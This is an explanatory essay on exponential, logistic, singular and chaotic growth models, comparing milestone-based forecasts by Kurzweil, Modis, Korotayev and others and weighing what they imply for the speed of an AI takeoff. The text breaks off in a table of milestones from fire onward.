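# Exponential, logistic or chaotic: growth patterns in evolution and technology, and what they say about AI takeoff

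## The growth curves and the question about AI takeoff

A growth curve describes how a quantity changes over time, such as the number of bacteria in a dish, the world's population or the speed of computers. Researchers have drawn such curves through the history of life and technology, and some extend them by analogy to artificial intelligence (AI). If change sped up in a regular way between the first cells and the microchip, the pattern may hold for AI too, and forecasters could use it to estimate how fast AI will change things. But people who study much the same history disagree about which curve it follows.

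In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution and technology follow a curve that keeps getting steeper. The first forms of life took billions of years to evolve. Major shifts during the Cambrian explosion (the rapid spread of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago) took tens of millions of years, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and by 2001 a new technological approach needed only a few years to displace an old one. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He granted that any single method eventually reaches its limits, but argued that another then takes over and growth continues.

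Others see an S-curve and place the present near its middle. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, fits one to a list of milestones that runs from the domestication of fire to AI. On his fit, the pace of change is at about its peak now, and the next cluster of breakthroughs, around 2050, will add less than AI does. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reaches a similar view, although the equation that matches his milestones goes to infinity in about 2027. He interprets that date as an inflection point, after which change slows over the long term, and finds no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil expects.

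Some people doubt that one smooth curve fits the whole record. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel lists several alternatives to smooth acceleration: three eras of steady growth, each faster than the last; three S-curves in a row; or, the one he finds most likely of these, irregular growth in each era with a rough upper limit on its speed. People sometimes call such a record chaotic, but mathematicians use that word only for a fixed rule so sensitive to its starting point that long-range prediction fails.

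If Kurzweil is right, AI arrives on the steepest stretch of the curve so far, with steeper ones to come. If Modis is right, AI is about as large a step as people will ever see, although an S-curve at its midpoint still has half its rise ahead. If history moves in bursts, AI may be starting a new one, and nobody can predict its speed or length by extending the old trend.

### What takeoff means

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. The argument that this transition might be short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and machine intelligence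 would far exceed human intelligence.

This loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applying it both when people still do nearly all the work and when AI does all of it, and including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. This breadth is useful because Good's argument establishes that there is a loop, but not how strong it is. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than two units in total.

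The length of an AI takeoff depends partly on how one defines its start and end. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra traces the classic definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures takeoff as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) to superintelligence. She finds both terms imprecise and proposes a test based on progress in the physical world. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, will those fields then make in each calendar year?

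People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve its own software to a vastly superhuman level within months, and then deliver centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. In the view Cotra labels slow, the feedback loop starts only once machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI, so change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated research will speed up progress somewhat, or just keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed. The disagreement matters because a country six months ahead in AI might be centuries ahead in weapons if takeoff is fast, but barely ahead if there is no takeoff.

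Cotra's test measures AI's effects, which can lag well behind its abilities. For that reason Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, separates a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff. He measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Actual automation may come years later if firms leave capable systems unused.

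### Three equations

Let A stand for whatever is growing and t for time. The expression dA/dt then means the rate at which A is changing at a given moment. The simplest rule makes this rate proportional to A itself:

dA/dt = kA

This is exponential growth, and the constant k is the percentage growth rate. Because k is fixed, the doubling time is fixed too, at about 0.69 divided by k. A quantity that grows at 7 per cent a year doubles roughly every ten years, whatever its size.

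Logistic growth adds a brake:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and barely slows growth. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, for example, A still grows at 99 per cent of its original percentage rate. The doubling time lengthens as A rises. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the percentage rate has fallen to half of k, but the absolute increase per year is at its peak. After that, A can't double again, because doubling would take it to or past the ceiling, which it only approaches gradually.

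Economists who model AI research often use a more flexible rule, the power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

The exponent r determines how strongly present ability affects further growth. At r = 0, the quantity grows in a straight line. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than a line, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge case because any departure from 1 makes the doubling time change over time.

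When the exponent r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 2, each takes half as long. If the first takes one year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is singular growth, in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens when r is barely above 1, but later. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, the equation reaches infinity in just under 15 years.

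Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The modellers claim that a singular curve may describe a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does, before some limit takes over. Ord also identifies growth that outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity, which matters for the models of AI speeding up AI research. Kurzweil's curve is also finite. He uses "singularity" to mean change so fast that it looks like a rupture to people living through it, and he states that the growth rates themselves stay finite.

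### Why early data hide the ceiling

We can compare three curves that start at 1 and have the same k. One is exponential and doubles every period. The other two are logistic, with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
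| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods the exponential has reached 32 and the lower logistic about 31. That three per cent gap is smaller than the error in most measurements of technology, let alone of prehistory. After ten periods the difference is plain, with the exponential at 1,024 and the logistic at about 506, but by then the logistic has completed half its rise. At period five, an observer would have had almost no basis for telling whether growth had a ceiling of a thousand, a ceiling of a million or no ceiling.

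A long run of steady doublings is no evidence that the doublings will continue, since every S-curve begins that way, and the fact that all exponential growth eventually ends is no reason to think it will end soon. To predict where growth will level off, a forecaster needs information beyond the curve itself, such as a physical limit, a shortage of some input, or the number of customers who have not yet bought the product.

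Fitting a more elaborate curve to the same points does not by itself provide evidence that the curve is right. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the economist David Roodman argues that if a modeller puts every mismatch down to unspecified error, any curve fits the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A fit starts to count as evidence once the modeller has specified what the errors should look like. For example, if an S-curve levels off in 1950 but the real population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 all fall on one side of the curve, which shows that the model is wrong.

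### What the curve counts

The shape of a curve also depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Chess programs are the standard example because their record is long and good. Our World in Data (2024) lists the highest-rated program for each year from 1985, using Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's rating as a straight line over time and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress.

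An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. So although a straight line in Elo suggests steady, unexciting improvement, Ord points out that one could just as well describe chess programs as improving exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

By convention, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A hypothetical program that gains 50 points a year and begins 400 points behind a grandmaster starts with odds of one to ten against him. The odds are even after eight years, ten to one after sixteen and a hundred to one after twenty-four, which is exponential growth with a doubling about every two and a half years. Ignoring draws, its share of games won rises from 9 per cent to 50, then 91, then 99, which is a logistic curve with its inflection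 point where the two players are equal. The same program has therefore improved linearly in Elo points, exponentially in odds and along an S-curve in share of games won. The S-curve levels off because nobody can win more than 100 per cent of games, so the levelling-off is no sign that the program has stopped getting better.

Singular growth survives some changes of scale that exponential growth does not. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, but if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm also reaches infinity on that date. A scale with an upper limit can still turn the infinity into a finite value. Ord gives the example of a machine whose average time between failures rises to infinity, while its reliability only rises to 100 per cent.

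A reader of any curve in this debate should therefore first ask what its author counted. Kurzweil counts computing speed per dollar, and also the time between one technological paradigm and the next. Modis counts "complexity", which he cannot measure directly, so he infers it from the gaps between milestones. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so a short gap must mean a large jump in complexity. He gets his good fit when he plots the result against the milestone's number instead of its date. Garfinkel and Roodman argue about population and economic output. Because these authors measure different things, they can disagree about the shape of history without contradicting one another, and none of them has measured the ability of an AI system.

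### Ceiling, distance and speed

People arguing about AI takeoff often conflate three questions: whether AI ability has a ceiling, how far that ceiling is above current ability, and how fast ability grows before reaching it.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI's abilities have some ceiling. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. How high the ceiling is remains much harder to settle, because AI could stall at any of several very different limits. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. Neural networks may use computing power poorly compared with methods nobody has found yet. Silicon chips fall short of what physics allows. The energy of a single star sets a far higher limit than any of these. Showing that growth must stop therefore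 doesn't show that it will stop anywhere near the human level.

Under exponential growth, a higher ceiling also delays the slowdown less than one might expect. In the table above, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by only ten periods. How long that is depends on the length of a period, and so on the speed of growth, which is independent of the curve's shape. Ord imagines AI research following exactly the path it would have followed with human researchers alone, but ten times faster, so that the curve keeps its shape while a decade of progress takes one year.

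Writers on AI often call a takeoff "slow" when they mean that it is smooth. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises this usage and suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time on average than a sudden one, since AI would be contributing to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. For a takeoff with no jumps, Davidson estimates about a 15 per cent chance that it lasts less than a year and about a 60 per cent chance that it lasts less than five. A takeoff that follows an S-curve can also be fast. If AI's ability can rise a thousandfold before it levels off, it reaches the midpoint, at about 500 times its starting level, after roughly ten times its initial doubling time. That is a century if ability at first doubles every decade, and ten months if it at first doubles every month.

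## Theory: series of S-curves, and where chaos enters

When one technology levels off, another with a higher ceiling may take over, as when transistors displaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits then displaced single transistors. Total ability can keep rising even though every technology follows an S-curve. The envelope, which is the curve drawn over the whole series, may have quite a different shape from the individual S-curves.

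### Adding four S-curves

Suppose four hypothetical technologies have ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and reach their midpoints in years 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each has the same growth rate, k, of 0.5 a year, so each at first doubles about every 1.4 years.

| Year | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.74 |
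| 20 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.55 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 67.6 |
| 35 | 1.0 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 179 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 610 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,104 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,111 |

From one midpoint to the next, the total rises about twelvefold, then tenfold, then ninefold. It doubles roughly every three years, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a nearly straight line with slight waves. This doubling time comes from the tenfold ratio between ceilings and the ten-year gap between midpoints, and the steepness of the individual curves has little effect on it. Growth stops after year 40 because the example has no fifth technology.

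This would be hard to predict in year 35. Suppose a fifth technology did exist, with a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 50. In year 35 it would add 5.5 to a total of 179, or about 3 per cent. By year 50 the total would be about 6,100 with it and 1,100 without it. The record up to year 35 is nearly the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to look for the fifth technology itself.

### Kurzweil's law and the larger S-curve

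Kurzweil builds his law of accelerating returns on this picture. He calls each general method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, a paradigm, and he adds two feedback loops to the succession of paradigms. People use the tools from one stage to build the next, and they put more money into improving a technology as it gets cheaper. He argues that the second loop makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

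His main example is computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth paradigm to follow.

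"Double exponential" growth of this kind is super-exponential but not singular, because Kurzweil has the time between paradigms halve every calendar decade. It would be singular if each gap were half as long as the one before. The calendar version gives his best-known figure, about 20,000 years of progress this century, measured at the pace of 2000. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the last, and the first at twice the pace of 2000, the ten decades add up to 20 + 40 + 80 and so on, or about 20,000 years.

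The two feedback loops give a reason to expect successors to come sooner, but they don't show that a successor always exists or that its ceiling will be higher. Kurzweil relies on the historical record for those claims, and in computing that record consists of four transitions from one technology to the next.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that the envelope is an S-curve too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four fairly distinct phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, one large S-curve describes the whole process. World energy use per person may be an unfinished series of S-curves. Seifritz and Hodgkin (1991), in *Nonlinear dynamics of the per capita energy consumption*, found that it had risen in logistic steps over 150 years and forecast a further rise of about 2.5 times by the middle of this century.

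Modis also offers a way to estimate how close an envelope is to its ceiling. In his construction, the small S-curves are tallest and last longest near the middle of the large one, then become smaller and briefer. The envelope has reached 80 per cent of its ceiling when each small curve lasts 41 per cent as long as the longest did, and 87 per cent when each lasts 30 per cent as long. By this reckoning, a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the model names change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology has reached 87 per cent of its ceiling.

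Kurzweil takes the same observation, that cycles keep getting shorter, as proof of acceleration. The two readings differ on the height of the steps. In the table of four technologies, each step is ten times as high as the last, whereas on Modis's envelope the late steps shrink. Deciding between them requires measuring how much each product launch added, not just counting launches. Modis's life-cycle rule is also hard to square with his other work, because it puts the midpoint where cycles are longest, while his fit to historical milestones puts it where the gaps are shortest. This may not be a flat contradiction, since milestones and product cycles are different things, but I can't see how a reader is to know which rule applies to a new case.

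Finding the envelope's ceiling is harder still. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that S-curves fitted to time series usually forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling, and he reports that his own forecast of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years. In his 2012 chapter, he fitted S-curves to world population. The curve from twentieth-century data is already flattening, but the curve from data since the time of Christ levels off around the year 2700 at 1,750 billion people.

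Modis also argues that growth below a tenth of its ceiling can't yet matter much to society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be trampled. If this held, it would apply directly to AI, because anything already important could grow only about tenfold more. His three examples (American oil, transistors per chip and world population) allow fourteenfold growth at most, but he takes their ceilings from fitted or assumed S-curves, so they can't test whether those ceilings are right. Computing also counts against the rule. On Kurzweil's figures, speed per dollar rose about 256-fold between 1950 and 1966 alone, when computers were already important enough to be used to predict Eisenhower's election.

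### LePoire's nested curves

In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the systems scientist David LePoire tries to combine accelerating growth with a ceiling. He divides the history of life into three phases, each with its own way of storing information. Biological evolution, which uses DNA, began about 5 billion years ago; human evolution, which relies on brains and speech, began 5 million years ago; and civilisation, which uses writing, began 5,000 years ago. Each phase contains about six smaller S-curves, each faster than the one before by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.16. He uses this factor because six such steps make up the thousandfold speed-up from one phase to the next.

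| Phase | Steps and their starting dates (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Life | life 5 billion; complex cells 1.5 billion; Cambrian animals 500 million; mammals 150 million; primates 50 million; hominids 15 million |
| Humans | humans 5 million; speech 1.5 million; fire 500,000; spread into new habitats 150,000; modern humans 50,000; farming 15,000 |
| Civilisation | cities 5,000; commercial revolution 1,500; science and exploration 500; industry 150; information technology 50 |

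Much of the regularity comes from rounding. This table dates the start of life to 5 billion years ago, but the Earth is only about 4.54 billion years old. LePoire (2023) acknowledges in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* that he approximates on a logarithmic scale. He also counts in years before the present and divides by the same factor each time, so the steps must pile up at the present. This would happen whenever the series was written, so the pile-up is not independent evidence that our own time is special.

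For the overall curve LePoire combines two equations. Let y be the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Accelerating returns give dy/dt = ky², which is singular, and ordinary logistic growth gives dy/dt = ky(1 − y). His combination is

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

Under ordinary logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. Here it is proportional to y(1 − y)², so it rises until y reaches one third of the ceiling and then falls. At that peak, it is about fifteen times as high as it was at 1 per cent of the ceiling. The absolute growth rate still peaks at half the ceiling.

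This equation shows what a singularity date might mean if growth has a limit. If k is 1 and growth starts at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the equation reaches infinity after 100 units of time without the brake, and reaches the midpoint after about 108 with it. If growth starts at 0.1 per cent, the two times are 1,000 and 1,013. So when data look hyperbolic and a ceiling of this kind exists, the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity is close to the date of the inflection point, which supports Korotayev's reading of 2027. But the date gives almost no information about the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold moves the midpoint by only a few per cent of the elapsed time, so a forecaster could get the turning point right and still be wrong by a factor of ten, or a thousand, about the level reached afterwards.

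LePoire uses the year 2000 as an illustrative turning point. If the second half of the curve mirrors the first, the twenty-first century would bring roughly as much change as the twentieth, without further acceleration. By 2023 he was writing more firmly that no singularity will arrive and that something like a large inflection seems to be under way. One of his reasons is that in the early 1970s world population stopped following its own trend toward a singularity.

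LePoire says he doesn't know why each phase has six steps. He suggests that a first step covering about 16 per cent of a problem is large enough to define it and small enough to manage, and that six steps of that size complete the job. The closest he comes to a test is the history of fundamental physics, where he finds S-curves for the separate subfields within a larger S-curve centred on the 1920s. If that pattern continues, string theory will be half complete by 2030 and one more stage of physics will follow it. This prediction at least has a date, but testing it would require defining what counts as half of string theory.

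### How the logistic rule becomes chaotic

Everything so far has been smooth. Chaos comes in when growth happens in steps, with the brake responding only once per step. Insects that breed once a year behave like this, since the size of one generation determines the size of the next. The ecologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, made the simplest such rule famous:

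x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the population in generation n, on a scale where a population of 1 would use up all its resources and leave no offspring, and r is the growth factor per generation while the population is small. The table shows x(n) for three values of r, starting from 0.2. The last column repeats r = 3.9 with a starting value of 0.201.

| Generation | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 | r = 3.9 | r = 3.9, start 0.201 |
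|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.512 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 0.513 | 0.303 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.799 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.513 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| 6 | 0.663 | 0.799 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| 7 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.156 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.656 | 0.799 | 0.514 | 0.397 |
| 11 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.345 | 0.717 |

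At r = 2.8, the population overshoots and undershoots by less each time, converging on 1 − 1/r, or about 0.643. At r = 3.2, it alternates forever between about 0.513 and 0.799, because a large generation leaves too little for its offspring and the small generation that follows has plenty. At r = 3.9, the values never settle. Two runs that start 0.001 apart are still close after four generations but unrelated by the eleventh, even though the equation contains no randomness.

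May described how, between these cases, the steady state gives way at r = 3 to a cycle of two values, then to cycles of four, eight, sixteen and so on, each over a narrower range of r. The chaotic region runs from about 3.57 to 4, but it contains narrow windows where the population settles into a regular cycle, such as one of three values just above 3.83.

A smooth logistic curve can't become chaotic. May notes that a system of continuous equations seems to need at least three interacting quantities for chaos, and the logistic equation has only one. Dividing the continuous equation into steps of length h gives May's rule with r = 1 + kh. Chaos then requires kh above 2.57, which means the quantity must be able to grow more than 3.57-fold between one adjustment to its limits and the next. An economy that grows at 7 per cent a year and adjusts once a year has an r of 1.07. Even something that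 can double between adjustments has an r of only 2 and rises smoothly to its ceiling.

The same problem arises in economics. *Chaotic Dynamics and Bifurcation in a Macro Model* takes a growth model from 1954, in which the workforce grows more slowly as output per head falls, and finds that the continuous and stepwise versions behave differently. A modeller who picks a long time step for convenience can create chaos that the economy doesn't have. Chaos caused by a delay is real only if the delay exists outside the model. An AI developer that multiplied its computing power fivefold before learning whether there was enough electricity would face such a delay, and would be in the range where the rule becomes unstable.

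### Fluctuations before and after growth

Modis and Alain Debecker applied the stepwise rule to industry in *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth* (1992). They argue that the usual derivation of chaos explains only the instability at the top of an S-curve, while writing the growth curve itself in discrete form also accounts for fluctuations at the bottom. False starts, steep rise and final instability would then all belong to one process. In their industrial examples, logistic growth alternates with periods of irregular fluctuation.

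A calculation with May's rule confirms the point about the usual derivation. Starting from 0.001 with r = 3.9, the population rises through 0.004, 0.015, 0.058, 0.214 and 0.655 before becoming erratic. The early half of the claim therefore depends entirely on the special discrete form.

In 2012, Modis attributed the fluctuations at the start of an S-curve to "infant mortality", since a young species or product may die before it is established, and those near its ceiling to the system's random search for balance. His example is US deaths from car accidents, which rose along an S-curve until the mid-1920s and then fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 people for decades. The public demanded safety when deaths rose, and he suggests that lawmakers relaxed speed limits when deaths fell.

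These explanations are sensible, but they don't involve chaos. A rabbit that eats a seedling is an accident from outside the growth rule. Ordinary noise would also make the top of the curve look disturbed. Suppose sales of a product grow by 50 per cent in a normal year, and chance moves them up or down by a tenth. During the steep rise, annual growth varies between 35 and 65 per cent, so sales increase every year. At the ceiling, the same shocks make sales rise in some years and fall in others. A chart would show orderly growth turning into disorder, even though the shocks were the same size throughout.

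Overlap between successors has much the same effect without any randomness. In the table of four technologies, the total grows by factors of 3.9, 2.7, 3.7 and 2.7 in successive five-year periods. Modis (2007), in *The normal, the natural, and the harmonic*, states as a general rule that sustained growth through replacement has to pass through good and bad "seasons". He calculates elsewhere that the smoothest succession occurs when the new process is 3 per cent complete as the old one reaches about 90 per cent, and that the growth rate then follows a regular wave, which is not chaotic.

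The size of the swings helps distinguish these explanations. At r = 3.57, where chaos in May's rule begins, the highest values are about 2.6 times the lowest, and at r = 3.9 the ratio is roughly ten. Swings of 10 or 20 per cent in a mature industry's output are too small to be chaos under May's rule, although other chaotic rules can produce smaller swings.

Ten years before Modis and Debecker, Bill Keepin directly tested the idea at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where researchers had a successful logistic model of how one technology takes market share from another. In *Chaos in Nonlinear Dynamics and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1982), he rewrote the model in discrete time steps for two competing technologies and found that it became chaotic only at highly unrealistic settings. This seems to me the best single piece of evidence against chaos being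 a normal stage in the life of a technology.

Animal populations are a fairer place to look for chaos, because many breed at discrete intervals. Turchin and Taylor (1992) analysed long population records of insects and vertebrates and found patterns ranging from stability to regular cycles. They judged that chaos probably occurs in nature too, but none of their vertebrate populations showed it.

### What evidence of chaos would look like

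Writers on long-run history often use chaos terms more loosely. Complexity researchers such as Stuart Kauffman use "edge of chaos" for a state between rigid order and disorder, where they think living and social systems adapt best. That is a hypothesis about how a system's parts are connected. In May's rule, chaos begins near r = 3.57, and nothing there makes a population grow faster or adapt better. LePoire uses the related word "bifurcation" for moments when a society or a species faces two possible paths. *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* (LePoire, 2014) likens economic waves of different lengths to the doubling cycles that come before chaos. But waves of different lengths can have different causes, and showing period doubling would require observing a single cycle double in length as some measurable pressure increased.

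A burst isn't evidence either. Four overlapping S-curves produce bursts, and so would a run of lucky inventions.

Evidence of chaos would come from a long series of precise measurements in which the system repeatedly returns close to earlier states. An analyst could then compare what happened next each time. In a chaotic system, similar states develop similarly for a while. In the table, for example, 0.303 leads to 0.824 and 0.311 leads to 0.835. Plotting each value against the next gives a single clean curve, whereas noise would give a scatter. Forecasts are good one step ahead, but their errors grow exponentially with each further step, as the gap between the two runs at r = 3.9 does. An experimenter who can adjust r can also look for the cycles of two, four and eight on the way to chaos.

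A list of milestones offers none of this. LePoire's list has eighteen entries, counting the Big Bang, which gives seventeen gaps and sixteen pairs of neighbouring gaps. Each gap is about a third as long as the one before, so the record never returns to an earlier state and there are no similar states to compare. The dates are also uncertain, sometimes by more than the length of the later gaps, and LePoire chose which events to include.

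## Lists of milestones from the origin of life to AI

A list of milestones can show whether the gaps between major events have shrunk in a regular way, though it can't reveal chaos. If the gaps have shrunk regularly, extending the pattern gives a date for the next event, and sometimes a date by which infinitely many events would have to happen. Much of the case for an accelerating history rests on two such lists, one by Theodore Modis and one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

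### Turning dates into a curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and society, with 302 dates in total. They included Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one by Modis himself. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer towards the past, choosing the buckets so that each held one cluster, and took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

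To infer complexity from the gaps between milestones, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. With all milestones assumed equally important, this gives

complexity added = importance ÷ years until the next milestone

Because every entry has the same importance, "complexity" here is one divided by the gap, and the curve contains no information beyond the dates.

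Modis plotted the result against the milestone's number, because on a calendar axis the line would lie flat for billions of years and then shoot up. An exponential over milestone number, unlike one over time, means that each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, about 0.47 in his fit. Such gaps add up to a finite total, so in calendar time the growth becomes infinite at a finite date. His exponential fit put the next milestone 13.4 years ahead, followed by gaps of 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and placed all future milestones within 26 years.

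Modis's alternative to the exponential was a bell curve, the slope of an S-curve, in which complexity per milestone rises, peaks and then falls symmetrically. The fitted curve peaked around 1990 and predicted 38 years until the next milestone. Modis preferred it, giving it a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. But these figures are the probabilities that a correct curve would miss the data by at least that much through chance, and 30 per cent is far too high to reject the exponential.

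The preference for the logistic over the exponential depends mostly on one data point, the Internet. On the exponential, it should have followed the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor after about 29 years, but Modis's dates give 45. His data are also sparsest here. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century, so Modis supplied recent dates himself. Because a single entry has no spread, he assigned it an average error. If he had counted the 1971 microprocessor as a separate milestone, complexity would have more than doubled at that step instead of rising by about a tenth.

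A reviewer pointed Modis to another list, thirteen "critical transitions" by Richard Coren. The same method put that list's peak around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he also called it fortuitous. The two dates are close on a scale of billions of years, but the 130-year gap matters to someone who wants to know whether change is speeding up now.

### Kurzweil, Panov and Korotayev

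Kurzweil reused Modis's milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present, with both axes logarithmic, got a nearly straight line and called the trend exponential. Korotayev pointed out that an exponential bends on such paper, and that the straight line belongs to a hyperbola. Borrowing a step from Panov, he turned each gap into a rate and fitted

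milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone a century 200 years before 2029, and about one a millennium 2,000 years before. The time left until 2029 roughly halves with each milestone. So Modis's "exponential" and Korotayev's "hyperbola" are essentially the same pattern, plotted against milestone number by Modis and against calendar date by Korotayev.

Panov's list has 20 entries, which he called biospheric revolutions, running from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis worked independently and had no source in common, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Yet the equations Korotayev fitted to the two lists match. The one for Panov's dates is 1.886 ÷ (2027 − year), and each equation explains about 99.9 per cent of the variation. Korotayev admits to serious doubts about how Panov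 and Modis chose and dated their events, and says he took their calculations seriously only after seeing the equations match.

The match rules out copying, but it could still arise because both men compiled their lists around the same time and ended them in the 1990s. If people remember recent events better than old ones, the milestones in two independent lists from the same years will cluster at about the same date.

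Other lists and methods give other dates. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber matched the chapters of human history to intervals that converge on 2040, each half as long as the one before. Grinin and colleagues used major transitions in technology and calculated a date in the early twenty-second century.

| List | Who set the date, and how | Date at which the gaps reach zero |
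|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | Modis, exponential over milestone number | about 2022 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev, hyperbola | 2029 |
| Panov's revolutions | Panov, his own method | 2004 |
| Panov's revolutions | Korotayev, hyperbola | 2027 |
| Chapters of human history | Schmidhuber, halving intervals | 2040 |
| Transitions in technology | Grinin and colleagues | early 22nd century |
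| Modis's milestones and others | Kurzweil, without fitting a curve to the list | 2045 |

Changing only the method shifts the predicted date of an infinite number of milestones by seven years for one list and by 23 years for the other. Two of the predicted dates have already passed without this happening.

The dates also don't show what will happen when they arrive. Panov went on to study the slowdown of science and technology. In 2018 Korotayev argued for an inflection point, largely because world population growth had slowed, having until then followed almost the same equation. But in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world stands on the threshold of an era of technological singularity"), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) examine the likelihood of human-level AI by 2027–2029 and of a fundamental change in how humanity evolves.

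### From fire to AI

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, covers only human history and leaves out earlier milestones, such as those involving galaxies and dinosaurs. The 128 events in the new data come from three of the old lists, suggestions by four scientists, and ChatGPT, which supplied 25 milestones that Modis checked and edited. The events form 14 clusters. The table uses the dates from Modis's 2026 paper, and the last two columns are calculated from those dates.

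| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Gap as a fraction of the previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, speech | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.50 |
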